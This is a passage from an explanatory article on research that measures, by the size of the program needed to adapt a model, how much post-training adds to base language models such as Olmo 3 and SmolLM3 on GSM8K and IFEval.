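Chen, Perin and colleagues had proposed a stricter definition in 2025, counting as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its final layer. By that definition, arithmetic reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to restrict the term to one part of the network.

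Counting bytes has its own weakness, because a short message can contain new information. For example, the rule that a jack counts as 11 in a card game takes only a few dozen bytes, but a model could not learn from any amount of pretraining that today's game uses it. The measure also ignores the effort of finding the program, which was considerable for LIMO's examples.

Post-training mostly shortened the program needed to get good performance from a model. The smaller Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, roughly the size of the model itself. That figure is probably far too high, because the arithmetic training set takes up only about 4 megabytes, and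 a program containing it could in principle repeat the training.

But post-training also raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach with SmolLM3, from 58 to 83 percent on GSM8K and from 50 to 71 percent on IFEval. If post-training only brought out abilities the base model already had, some program should be able to adapt the base model to reach the higher scores too. None of the programs they tried did, though a better one may exist. Post-training had included training data for both tests, but the programs that adapted the base model for GSM8K also used similar problems, so practice on such problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference.
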